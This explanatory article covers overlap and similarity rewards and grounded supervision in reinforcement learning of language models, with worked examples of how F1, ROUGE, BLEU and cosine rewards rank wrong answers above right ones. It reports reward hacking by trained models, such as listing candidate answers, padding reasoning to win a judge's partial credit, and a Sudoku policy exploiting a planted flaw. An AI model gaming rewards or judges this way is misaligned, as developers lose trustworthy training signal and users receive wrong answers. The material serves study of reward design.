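# Surface-overlap rewards and grounded supervision in training language models

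## What is being rewarded when a model is trained to match a text?

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of existing writing. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Only this score, called the reward, enters the update, whatever the developers intended it to measure.

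A program can often check a sum or a piece of code directly. An answer to a question about a document is harder to check, because a good answer must be both true and based on the document, and no short formula computes that. Developers therefore use a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for the quality they want. A surface-overlap reward scores the model's text by its resemblance to a reference text prepared in advance. Grounded supervision instead makes the training signal depend on whether the model found, attended to or relied on the passage that answers the question. Either kind is vulnerable to reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward without improving the quality it stands in for.

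In an invented example, the input contains two sentences, "Arden Mill closed in 1931" and "Arden Lodge closed in 1913". The question is when Arden Mill closed, and the reference answer is "Arden Mill closed in 1931". The sentence about the Mill is the gold evidence, the passage that annotators have marked as sufficient to answer the question. The sentence about the Lodge is a distractor, which resembles the gold evidence but does not support the answer. The two sentences differ in two words, and their years use the same four digits.

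### From scores to updates

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy during training. Most of the experiments turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematical model. PPO, an older method, trains a second network of comparable size to predict the reward, and compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts for the same prompt.

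The loop runs as follows. For each question the policy samples a group of G rollouts (64 in DeepSeekMath's own training run). The reward function scores every one, giving r₁ to r_G. Each score then becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When a single score covers the whole output, every token in rollout i receives the same advantage. The optimiser raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Two brakes limit the movement: a clipping rule caps how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from an earlier copy of itself. (That copy goes by the name "reference model" and has nothing to do with the reference answer.)

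*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains that a rollout whose reward is below the group mean has a negative advantage and becomes less likely, even if the reward looks high on its own. Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group of two with unequal rewards, the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the gap between them was 0.9 or 0.01. Some implementations compute the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, including the one in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and there the pair gets ±0.71. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and reward diversity, among the things that determine how informative the advantage is. For overlap rewards, the absolute score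 therefore matters little compared with which rollout in the group scores higher and, in larger groups, how the scores are spaced.

If all rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as Wan and colleagues note. Rare successes, by contrast, get large advantages. With rewards of 0 and 1, a single correct rollout among 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9, while each correct rollout in a group that is half right gets 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Some researchers drop the division, but the textbook cautions that this gives less weight to hard questions on which a few rollouts succeeded, and those may be the valuable ones.

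### The measures of resemblance

Most of these measures began as ways to grade finished systems. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces how they became rewards. Researchers trained text generators to predict the next token of a human-written text but judged them by other scores, which reinforcement learning could optimise directly. In the 2010s, researchers in translation, captioning and summarisation used it with lexical overlap as the reward. Below, "token" in the name of an overlap measure usually means a whole word, A is the words of the model's answer, and B is the words of the reference.

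**Exact match** gives a reward of 1 if the answer equals the reference after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. The version in *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lowercases both texts, strips punctuation and accepts any entry on a list of correct answers. **Substring match** gives a reward of 1 if the normalised reference appears anywhere in the answer, so the model can put it in a longer sentence or list several candidates and be rewarded for one of them. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains a model to use a search engine simulated by a second model, reports that the trained model wrote overlong answers under an "exact match" reward to improve the odds of including the right one. That tactic fails if the whole answer must equal the reference, so the check was probably closer to a substring match.

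**Token-level F1** gives partial credit. Precision P is the share of answer words that also occur in the reference, recall R is the share of reference words that also occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$P=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|},\qquad R=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

ZeroSearch replaced its earlier reward with the right-hand form. *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, counts repeated words separately, ignores "a", "an" and "the", and takes the best score over several references. Wan and colleagues define the measure over sets, in which a repeated word counts once, so "Paris Paris" against "Paris" scores 1 by their definition and 0.67 by SQuAD's. SQuAD's results for human readers show why partial credit is useful. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of their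 mismatches came from inessential phrases. For example, one person wrote "monsoon trough" where another had written "movement of the monsoon trough", a pair that scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1.

**Jaccard overlap** divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two texts together:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Over sets, J equals F1/(2 − F1), so the two measures always put answers in the same order and differ only in the spacing.

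Neither Jaccard nor F1 takes account of word order. **ROUGE-L** does, through the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It belongs to a family of measures that *ROUGE* (2004) proposed for comparing machine summaries with human ones. With precision P = LCS/|A| and recall R = LCS/|B|, where the bars now count every word, it is

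$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

The parameter β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026), which uses the measure to grade summaries of dialogues, gives 1 as the usual value. The phrases "rain fell in spring" and "in spring rain fell" share all four words, so F1 is 1, but their longest common subsequence has two words, so ROUGE-L is 0.5.

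**BLEU** counts matching runs of one to four consecutive words, known as n-grams. For each length n it computes pₙ, the share of the answer's n-grams that occur in the reference, and caps the credit for repeats. It then takes a geometric mean and multiplies by a brevity penalty BP:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}w_n\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

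Here c is the length of the answer, r is the length of the closest reference, and the weights wₙ are normally one quarter each. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, compares the penalty to a cheating detector, since without it a two-word translation that matched part of the reference would have perfect precision. BLEU scores short texts harshly. For example, the two sentences about rain share no three-word sequence, so p₃ is zero and the plain formula returns zero. Implementations commonly add a small constant to avoid this. BLEU was built for translation, but *BLEUBERI* (2025) uses it as a reward for following instructions.

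The **cosine reward** replaces words with geometry. A separate encoder network maps each text to an embedding, a vector of several hundred or more numbers that tends to lie near the vectors of texts with similar content. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the answer's vector u and the reference's vector v:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine reward is attractive because it can give a high score to a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference. In practice, the values bunch together near the top of the range. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) compares generated explanations with reference explanations. Because cosines among explanations are generally high, it uses a difference of cosines and multiplies it by four, which brings the reward roughly into the range from 0 to 1. Under GRPO, this scaling would not matter if the cosine were the only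 reward, but the total also includes a separate reward for the correct final answer. Some designs combine the cosine with other measures. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026), which trains models that take images as well as text, mixes it with an automatic check for contradiction and an F1 over named entities, then converts the mixture to +1 or −1 at a threshold.

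### Why developers use them

The first reason to score outputs against a reference text is cost. Papineni argued for BLEU on the grounds that human evaluation is slow and expensive, whereas references need writing only once and each later comparison takes seconds. The saving is greater in reinforcement learning because training produces so many outputs to score. In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) used 512 prompts per batch and eight rollouts per prompt, which makes 4,096 outputs per batch.

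Overlap rewards are also attractive because they are dense, meaning they vary with partial success. If none of eight rollouts matches the reference exactly, exact match scores them all zero and GRPO gets no learning signal, while F1 usually gives them different scores that GRPO can learn from. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) makes a similar point about long answers, whose quality lies on a spectrum. Partial credit matters less for short answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares reward shapes across seven benchmarks and finds that training on exact match alone had the smallest disadvantage on PopQA, where the answers are short names.

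An alternative to string comparison is a judge, a second language model that grades the answer. Judges cost more, and a policy can learn to fool them. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) reports that in early runs its agent padded its reasoning with plausible phrases until the judge gave partial credit for entities the agent had never named. Exact string matching avoided the problem. Cost is now a weaker objection, because Wan and colleagues found that an inexpensive judge agreed with a stronger one on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. They also name seven earlier projects that trained research agents on F1, so overlap rewards are well established even though they can rank a wrong answer first.

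### Attention

Grounded supervision often involves the model's internals, usually its attention. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token's internal vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head determines how much information to draw from every token so far. *OISD* (2026), a training method that acts directly on attention, describes the material available at each step as the prompt plus everything the model has already generated.

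At position t, a head computes a query vector q_t, and for each token j up to that point a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j. The attention weight on token j is

$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the head's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 such sets of weights for every token it writes, so any statement about "the" attention of a model involves a choice of layers and heads, or an average over them.

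The attention mass on evidence is the sum of the weights on the tokens of the gold evidence. Suppose that just before the model writes the year in the Arden example, one head puts 0.30 of its weight on the Mill sentence, 0.25 on the Lodge sentence and 0.45 on the question and the answer so far. The attention mass on evidence is 0.30. Counting only the two sentences of the input would make it 0.55. Published figures differ in this way, so they are not always comparable. A large weight also does not establish that the answer depended on the passage.

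### Three forms of grounded supervision

In the first form, the model has to select or quote its evidence. In text-only experiments, Chen and colleagues divide a long document into numbered chunks and have the model list the chunks it needs before answering. The reward compares that list with the gold list. Rewarding recall alone would favour listing every chunk, so they use the same weighted mean of precision and recall as ROUGE-L, with β set to 2 so that recall counts for more.

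Other methods train attention directly. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) does this in vision-language models, which convert an image into tokens that the heads can attend to like words. It adds a loss that grows as the model's attention over the image moves away from a target distribution placed on the evidence. The loss applies only to rollouts whose reward reaches a threshold. When the reward records only whether the final answer is right, the threshold acts as a correctness gate, which withholds the grounding signal from wrong answers.

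The remaining form depends on a counterfactual test, which removes or alters the evidence and measures how the output, or its probability, changes. In the Arden example, one could delete the Mill sentence and see whether "1931" becomes less likely. *Faithful-MR1* (2026), again on vision-language models, masks the relevant part of the image and identifies the response tokens whose predictions shift. It then rewards correct rollouts that attend to the image more strongly at those tokens than elsewhere.

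As in these examples, most experiments on attention to evidence use vision-language models, and most text-only experiments reward selection or quotation. A gain in one group is weak evidence of a gain in the other.

### What is measured, and against what

Designers of these methods make two separate choices that descriptions tend to treat as one. They choose what to measure, such as shared words or attention weights, and what to compare it with, such as the reference answer or the gold evidence.

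| Quantity | Yardstick | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Reference answer | Base agent of Wan and colleagues |
| Shared chunk numbers | Gold evidence | Chen and colleagues |
| Attention over the image | Target placed on the evidence | *Attend to Evidence* |
| Attention in an earlier layer | The model's own final layer | *OISD* |

OISD, in the last row, trains attention without any annotation of where the evidence lies. It pulls an earlier layer's attention towards the final layer's on rollouts with a positive advantage and pushes it away on the others. If the final layer attends to the wrong passage, comparing the two layers does not reveal the mistake.

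Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, train a small scoring network on attention maps and internal vectors. It learns to rank rollouts that reached the correct answer above those that did not, and to score real attention maps above scrambled ones. Shuffling the attention summaries cut its ranking accuracy from 78.55% to 62.54% on the smaller of two models, which shows that the scorer uses the attention. Adding its score to standard training raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by an average of 2.88 percentage points. The problems were text-only mathematics, with no passage to find and no gold evidence to compare with. The method rewards attention patterns that accompany correct answers, so it falls outside grounded supervision as defined here.

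An overlap formula can also supply a grounded signal. In the Arden example, the reference answer and the gold evidence happen to be the same string, "Arden Mill closed in 1931". A program that computes F1 against that string gives a surface-overlap reward if it scores the model's final answer. If it instead scores the sentence the model quoted from the input as evidence, it checks whether the model picked out the right passage.

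## How can a wrong answer score higher than a right one?

Overlap measures give every word the same weight, but whether an answer is true often depends on just one word. In the Arden example, the reference answer is "Arden Mill closed in 1931". A rollout that reads "Arden Mill closed in 1913" has the wrong year, but four of its five words match, so its F1 is 2 × 4/(5 + 5) = 0.8. A rollout that reads "It shut down in 1931" is right, but only "in" and "1931" match, so its F1 is 0.4. In a GRPO group of these two, the wrong answer gets an advantage of +1 and the right one gets −1, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely.

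A spurious match is a high overlap or similarity score for an output that is wrong or unsupported. If a model copies the distractor word for word, its output, "Arden Lodge closed in 1913", shares three words with the reference and scores 0.6, which is higher than the correct paraphrase's score. A model that correctly guesses "Arden Mill closed in 1931" without using the passage also produces a spurious match, scoring 1 because the formula does not include the input.

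Other overlap measures also score the wrong answer above the right paraphrase. Jaccard overlap gives them 0.67 and 0.25, ROUGE-L gives 0.8 and 0.4, and BLEU gives 0.67 and 0. Exact match gives both answers 0, so it doesn't favor the wrong one, but the pair then gives GRPO no training signal.

A group of four rollouts makes it easier to see what F1 pays for:

| Rollout | Correct | F1 | Advantage |
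|---|---|---|---|
| Arden Mill closed in 1931 | yes | 1.0 | +1.26 |
| Arden Mill closed in 1913 | no | 0.8 | +0.63 |
| It shut down in 1931 | yes | 0.4 | −0.63 |
| It shut down in 1913 | no | 0.2 | −1.26 |

Getting the year right adds 0.2 to F1 in either phrasing, and using the reference's phrasing adds 0.6 with either year, so the phrasing raises the score three times as much as the fact. The policy has no access to the reference, but it can often predict the phrasing because here the reference reuses the words of the question. Restating the question also carries over to new questions, whereas "1931" is useful only for this one.

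A single wrong word lowers the score less when the reference is longer. An answer that copies an n-word reference with one word wrong scores (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five words and 0.95 for twenty. If the reference is just "1931", "Arden Mill closed in 1913" scores 0 and "It shut down in 1931" scores 0.33, so the correct answer ranks higher. Short references are one of the conditions under which overlap can be good enough, but they also allow a different tactic.

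### Listing candidates

Suppose the reference is one word and the model has narrowed the answer down to k equally likely candidates. If it names one of them, F1 is 1 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the average is 1/k. If it lists all k, precision is 1/k and recall is 1, which gives

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\frac{1}{k}\cdot 1}{\frac{1}{k}+1}=\frac{2}{k+1}$$

Listing has a higher average score than guessing when 2/(k + 1) > 1/k, which is true for every k above 1. As k grows, the list's average score approaches twice the guess's.

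| Candidates | One guess, average under any of the three rewards | List, F1 | List, exact match | List, substring match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |

Exact match removes the incentive completely, while substring match makes it much stronger.

The candidates do not have to be equally likely. If the best has probability p₁ and the next has p₂, naming both earns (p₁ + p₂) × 2/3, which is more than p₁ whenever p₂ is over half of p₁. A model that is 60% sure of 1931 and gives 1913 the other 40% therefore averages 0.60 by committing itself and 0.67 by writing "1931, 1913". (Writing "1931 or 1913" spoils the trick: the answer now has three words and scores 0.5.)

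On any single question, GRPO still reinforces a correct guess more than the list, because the guess scores 1 and the list scores 0.67. The list gains over many questions where the model cannot tell the candidates apart, because guesses get positive and negative advantages about equally often, while the list scores slightly above the group average each time. Trained models do learn versions of this tactic. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports strings of emotion words from a model trained to name emotions, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports excessive numbers of critiques under a recall-based reward.

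### Why an embedding can miss the decisive word

A cosine reward should do better on a paraphrase such as "It shut down in 1931", but the encoder fits a whole sentence into one vector, and topic and phrasing determine much of that vector's direction. The way people write makes this worse. Reversing a statement usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words (Frias, 2026, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*). In Frias's test sentences, reversals had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06.

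Negation is the best-documented case. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One widely used encoder, bge-large, gave the paraphrase a cosine of 0.89 and the negation 0.94. Eight of nine encoders scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. The effect can also appear in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between two long sentences about research grants that differ only in "may" and "may very well". Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98.

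These are picked examples, and the averages are milder. Across the benchmark from which Cao drew the polar bear sentence, encoders placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in 77.25% of cases, counting only paraphrases that people had rated as nearly equivalent. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, arrived at similar rates by another route. They converted sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, edited the graphs, and generated altered sentences from them. They then counted how often 29 embedding models scored the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase:

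| Alteration | Altered sentence scored at least as high |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 30.96% |
| Negation | 29.17% |
| Roles swapped ("The tiger bites the snake") | 20.84% |
| Detail removed | 10.33% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | 8.69% |

When the true paraphrase shared most of its words with the original, many of the models scored above 0.9 on a combined accuracy measure. With more freely worded paraphrases, the best model scored only 0.80 and the worst 0.34. A cosine reward may therefore also give a low score to a correct answer in new words, though less predictably than F1 does.

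Numbers seem even harder for embedding models to tell apart. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two candidate answers that differed only in the figure. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, against 50% for random choice. On four-digit integers, they scored 50.0%. A cosine reward compares an answer with a reference rather than a question, and another of their experiments is closer to that case. They embedded 1,000 versions of one sentence about a shareholding, each with a different number from 1 to 1,000, and found that the cosines between neighbouring versions "collapse near one". They think the shared context takes up most of the vector's capacity. They left dates out of their questions, but it is reasonable to infer that "1913" and "1931"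 would be just as hard to separate.

Frias tested whether the decisive word is missing from the vector or the phrasing outweighs it by constructing reversals and restatements with equal word overlap. Two of the nine encoder configurations then separated the two well, scoring a random restatement above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The configuration that Frias had found in a deployed system stayed near 50%. So some encoders do capture a reversal, and the choice of encoder matters a good deal. But nothing equalises word overlap within a GRPO group, where one rollout may echo the reference while another uses its own words.

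The deployed system, where wording was not controlled, was meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original, using a cosine below 0.60 as the trigger. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. All 56 scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, so none triggered the alarm. Another 15 rewrites that kept the meaning scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so no threshold could separate the two groups. The study is small, with ten pairs per condition and one author, and it concerns automatic checks rather than training rewards, although the score is the same.

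Rescaling cannot repair a bad ranking. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) pays nothing for cosines up to a threshold τ and stretches the rest over the range from 0 to 1:

$$R=\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\quad\text{for } s>\tau$$

With an illustrative threshold of 0.8, Cao's paraphrase at 0.89 would get a reward of 0.45 and the negation at 0.94 would get 0.70. The negation still scores higher, as it would under any formula that increases with cosine similarity.

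### Are cosine scores arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, make a more radical criticism. They study recommender models, which learn one vector per user and one per item so that the dot product of the two predicts whether the user will choose the item. Collect the learned parameters in matrices A (for users) and B (for items), so that predictions depend only on the product ABᵀ. Now take any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, which stretches or shrinks each dimension separately, and replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹. The product becomes

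$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = A\,D\,D^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top$$

so every prediction stays the same. If the training objective penalises only the size of this product, it has no way to prefer one D over another. The cosines between items, however, do depend on D.

Rescaling the dimensions can greatly change the cosine between two item vectors. The items (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Shrinking the second dimension by a factor of ten gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. Shrinking the first dimension instead gives a cosine of −0.98. In both cases, the user vectors stretch to compensate, so the model's recommendations stay the same. In one case that Steck and colleagues work out, the cosine between any two different items is zero.

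Their proof covers linear models trained in this way. A common alternative, which penalises the sizes of the two sets of vectors separately, fixes the scaling and gives unique cosines, though nobody has shown that these are the most meaningful ones. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them. They also suggest training directly on the cosine as a remedy, and the proof does not apply to a text encoder trained that way. The measured failures on negations and numbers are therefore stronger evidence against cosine rewards than the proof is. The proof still gives a reason not to assume that a cosine reflects meaning just because the model that produced the vectors performs well at its own task.

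### How optimisation enlarges the error

Training repeats the comparison between answers many times, so a modest gap in reward can become a large gap in probability. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy limits this. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y of the current policy π, where π₀ is the starting policy. With a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty, training aims to maximise

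$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Differentiate with respect to the probability of each output, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero:

$$R(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

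Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies this result with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

For two particular outputs, the constant of proportionality cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{wrong})}{\pi^*(\text{right})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{wrong})}{\pi_0(\text{right})}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{wrong}}-R_{\text{right}}}{\beta}\right)$$

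Suppose the starting policy is three times as likely to write the right answer, "It shut down in 1931", as the wrong one, "Arden Mill closed in 1913", but the wrong answer's F1 score is 0.4 higher. At β = 0.1, the exponential factor is e^(0.4/0.1), or about 54.6. Dividing by three makes the wrong answer about 18 times as likely as the right one. At β = 0.05, it is nearly 1,000 times as likely. At β = 1, the factor is only about 1.5, so the right answer is still twice as likely as the wrong one. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.36.

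Under the same formula, the correct answer "Arden Mill closed in 1931" has an F1 of 1, so at β = 0.1 it gains on the wrong answer by a factor of e², about 7.4. It finishes ahead if the starting policy writes it at least a seventh as often as the wrong answer. When the reference is correct, a correct answer has the highest possible F1, and a policy that can find that answer will converge on it. But a policy that cannot tell the Mill from the Lodge can still learn the reference's phrasing, and it will then write both years in that phrasing.

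Weak penalties may also make a model's outputs less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1, any advantage in average reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting policy as the penalty weight β shrinks. It predicts that real networks will then collapse onto ever fewer outputs, because putting nearly all the probability on one high-scoring output is easy to learn. The prediction is qualitative, and in that setting the remaining outputs are at least valid. Under an overlap reward, the remaining output could be a stock phrase with the wrong content.

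The figure of 18 does not apply directly to GRPO, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the policies GRPO settles on do not follow the exponential formula. It also finds that, for large groups, the penalty loses relative weight as the policy concentrates on one output, because the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks. If that output is wrong, the penalty does less to restrain the policy as it converges on the mistake.

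### What makes a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward that policy π earns, and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if that set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

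A proxy reward is hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Suppose π always writes "Arden Mill closed in 1913" and π′ always writes "It shut down in 1931", which is correct. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, moving from π′ to π lowers the true reward from 1 to 0 but raises F1 from 0.4 to 0.8, so F1 is hackable.

One of their examples, a cleaning robot, closely resembles overlap measures. The true value of cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. It therefore scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone (2 against 1), although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). If the kitchen were worth 2, the same proxy would be unhackable. Equal rewards are harmless only if the true values don't differ too much. F1 gives equal credit for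 each matching word, but in the Arden question nearly all of the value is in the year.

The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all those that choose at random between outputs, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. Even exact match is hackable by this definition, although it never scores a wrong answer above a right one. A policy that always writes "It shut down in 1931" is always correct but scores 0, while one that writes the reference half the time and the wrong year otherwise scores 0.5 despite being correct only half the time. Calling a reward hackable in this sense means only that optimising it could go wrong somewhere, which is true of almost every usable reward.

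*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict standard, based on whether the proxy correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on this definition and also describes it as less strict. The two standards give different results for the Arden answers. Among all possible policies, the one with the highest F1 writes the reference itself, which is correct, so F1 is not hackable there by the newer definition.

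Listing candidates is hacking under both definitions. If a base policy always names one of k candidates it cannot tell apart, and the reference is one word, F1 matches correctness exactly on that policy's outputs, giving 1 for every right guess and 0 for every wrong one. But the policy can maximize its expected F1 by listing all k candidates. If a list does not count as an answer, this lowers its expected true reward from 1/k to 0.

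### Misled and gamed

The two examples go wrong in different ways. A reward misleads when it ranks ordinary outputs badly, as F1 does when it puts "Arden Mill closed in 1913" above "It shut down in 1931". This can happen without any exploitation, since an untrained policy might write either sentence. A policy games a reward when training shifts its outputs towards a kind that exploits the reward, such as the list. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, using "misspecification" for a proxy that fails to preserve the true order of preference and "reward hacking" for optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward and a worse true reward.

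Developers can detect a misleading reward before training by sampling answers from the starting policy, marking them by hand, and counting how often a wrong answer outscores a right one. But F1 with one-word references would pass this test perfectly as long as the starting policy never writes lists. The weakness appears only after the outputs have changed, so developers have to keep reading samples during training.

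Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, show how far a reward can diverge from correctness. They trained a small model to complete Sudoku grids, using a classifier's estimate that the grid was valid as the reward. This reward was learned and was not an overlap measure, but a program can check whether a Sudoku grid is actually valid. Among the classifier's million training examples, they planted 500 invalid grids labelled as valid, all ending in the digit 7. The classifier was still 99.3% accurate on test data. During reinforcement learning, the share of outputs ending in 7 rose to about 85%, compared with 0.1% of the correct completions. The average reward passed 0.8, but the share of completed grids that were valid stayed below 15% throughout training. A model trained to imitate the examples labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, got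 74.7% right.

Pang and colleagues ran this training with a KL penalty and tuned its weight, β, to give the highest reward on validation data. That choice favours gaming, because the proxy reward then determines how strong the penalty is. A stronger penalty can help, but in some of their other experiments even a large β did not remove the unwanted outputs.

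## Have trained models exploited overlap and similarity rewards?

Pang and colleagues deliberately put the flaw in their Sudoku reward, so their experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find a weakness, but not that ordinary rewards have one. Overlap and similarity rewards do have weaknesses, and trained models have exploited them in summarisation, question answering, the training of automatic judges and mathematics. The evidence is uneven because the summarisation experiments include human ratings and comparison models, while most of the recent cases are short remarks about training runs that the developers abandoned.

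### Summaries trained on ROUGE

The oldest and best-documented case comes from *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), in which Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The network first learned by imitation, predicting each next word of a human-written summary. They then trained one copy on ROUGE-L alone and another on a mixture of ROUGE-L and imitation. Only the training objective differed between the copies, so the comparison is controlled.

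Their method works like GRPO with a different baseline. For each article the model writes one summary yˢ by sampling, and another, ŷ, by choosing the most probable word at every step. With r as the ROUGE-L score and x as the article, the loss is

$$L_{RL}=\big(r(\hat y)-r(y^s)\big)\sum_t\log p(y^s_t\mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},x)$$

If the sampled summary scores higher than ŷ, the bracket is negative, and minimising the loss makes the sampled summary more probable. If it scores lower, the sampled summary becomes less probable. The loss contains no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

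Human raters then scored the summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 on readability (how well written the summary was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). Five people rated each summary, without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
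| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

ROUGE-1 measures shared single words. Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the highest scores on both measures in the table but the worst ratings from people. The most common fault was a run of short, broken-off sentences towards the end.

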